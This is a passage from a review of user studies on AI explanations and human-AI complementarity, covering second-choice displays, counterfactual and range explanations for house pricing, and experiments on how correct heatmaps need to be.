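Another option is to show the model's second choice as well as its first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions for which the model had low confidence. Seeing both answers clearly helped people on the 46 questions the model got right, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 it got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

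In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model. Different groups saw no explanation, feature importance scores, a single altered house that would get a different prediction, or ranges of feature values that would change the prediction. Only the group shown ranges made significantly better estimates than the group without explanations. The study found no significant difference between the three kinds of explanation, although Röber and colleagues describe the ranges as clearly superior.

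People who had seen ranges were also more willing to let the model set the price instead of setting it themselves. This was usually a good choice, because participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment. But Röber and colleagues don't report separate results for houses that the model priced badly, where the same willingness would do harm.

The evidence for contrasting cases is weaker. Showing the single altered house did not significantly improve estimates. In the 2023 study of a faulty system, participants found explanations of what would have changed the decision no more helpful than explanations of what caused it.

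Changing how people use the AI's advice may protect them from wrong advice better than changing the explanation. Spillner and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on designs that force people to think, for example by making them decide before they see the AI's advice. These designs reduced the acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less. Spillner and colleagues suspect that such designs could also lead people to reject good advice, because the longer their own participants spent on a first choice, the less likely they were to change it.

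### Getting a false picture of the model

Röber and colleagues also tested how well participants understood the model by asking them to guess its predictions for new houses without seeing an explanation. None of the groups that had earlier seen explanations did significantly better than the group that had not.

Unfaithful explanations can have lasting harmful effects on the people who read them. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) reports an experiment with 160 people, some of whom received correct advice with incorrect explanations. They inferred flawed ways of reasoning from the explanations, and these still hampered them after they had stopped working with the AI.

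Real attributions are often only partly wrong, so Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how wrong they were. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each line had 200 points, and its class depended on whether a particular stretch of 30 points contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to find the right stretch.

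Baer and colleagues gave one group a heatmap that covered exactly the right stretch. For the other groups, they shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area was correct. Participants practised on 20 lines and learned the AI's answer after each guess. They then predicted its answers for 20 more lines without feedback, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

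| Heatmap correctness | Participants | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern | Named a wrong pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 | 31 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 | 25 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 | 37 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 | 33 |

Participants' accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% heatmap correctness than at 100%. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The averages also don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others did little better than guessing. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 15 right.

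Baer and colleagues interpret the results as showing a threshold, because accuracy hardly fell between 70% and 55%. But at 70% it was only 4.4 points above guessing, so it had little room to fall. A steady decline that stops at the level of guessing would look much the same.

The experiment also had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the shifted heatmaps misled people or just failed to help them. Wrong ideas about the AI were common even with perfect heatmaps, where 31 of the 51 participants named a wrong pattern. Nine of them still predicted at least 16 answers correctly, so some may have understood more than they could put into words.

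A reader can also misuse a correct attribution. Some students in the study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues saw importance scores without signs and looked for patterns in the scores alone. One decided that a wine belonged to the first type whenever "Vinegar Taint" scored higher than alcohol, whatever the actual values of the two features.

The simulated AI in the experiment by Baer and colleagues never made a mistake, so a correct heatmap was right about both the AI and the task. They propose varying correctness about the AI and correctness about the task separately, to test whether people notice flawed reasoning when an explanation describes it correctly. Asking people whether they understand the AI probably wouldn't answer this question. In the group with 55% correct heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but only two of the 48 participants named the right pattern.
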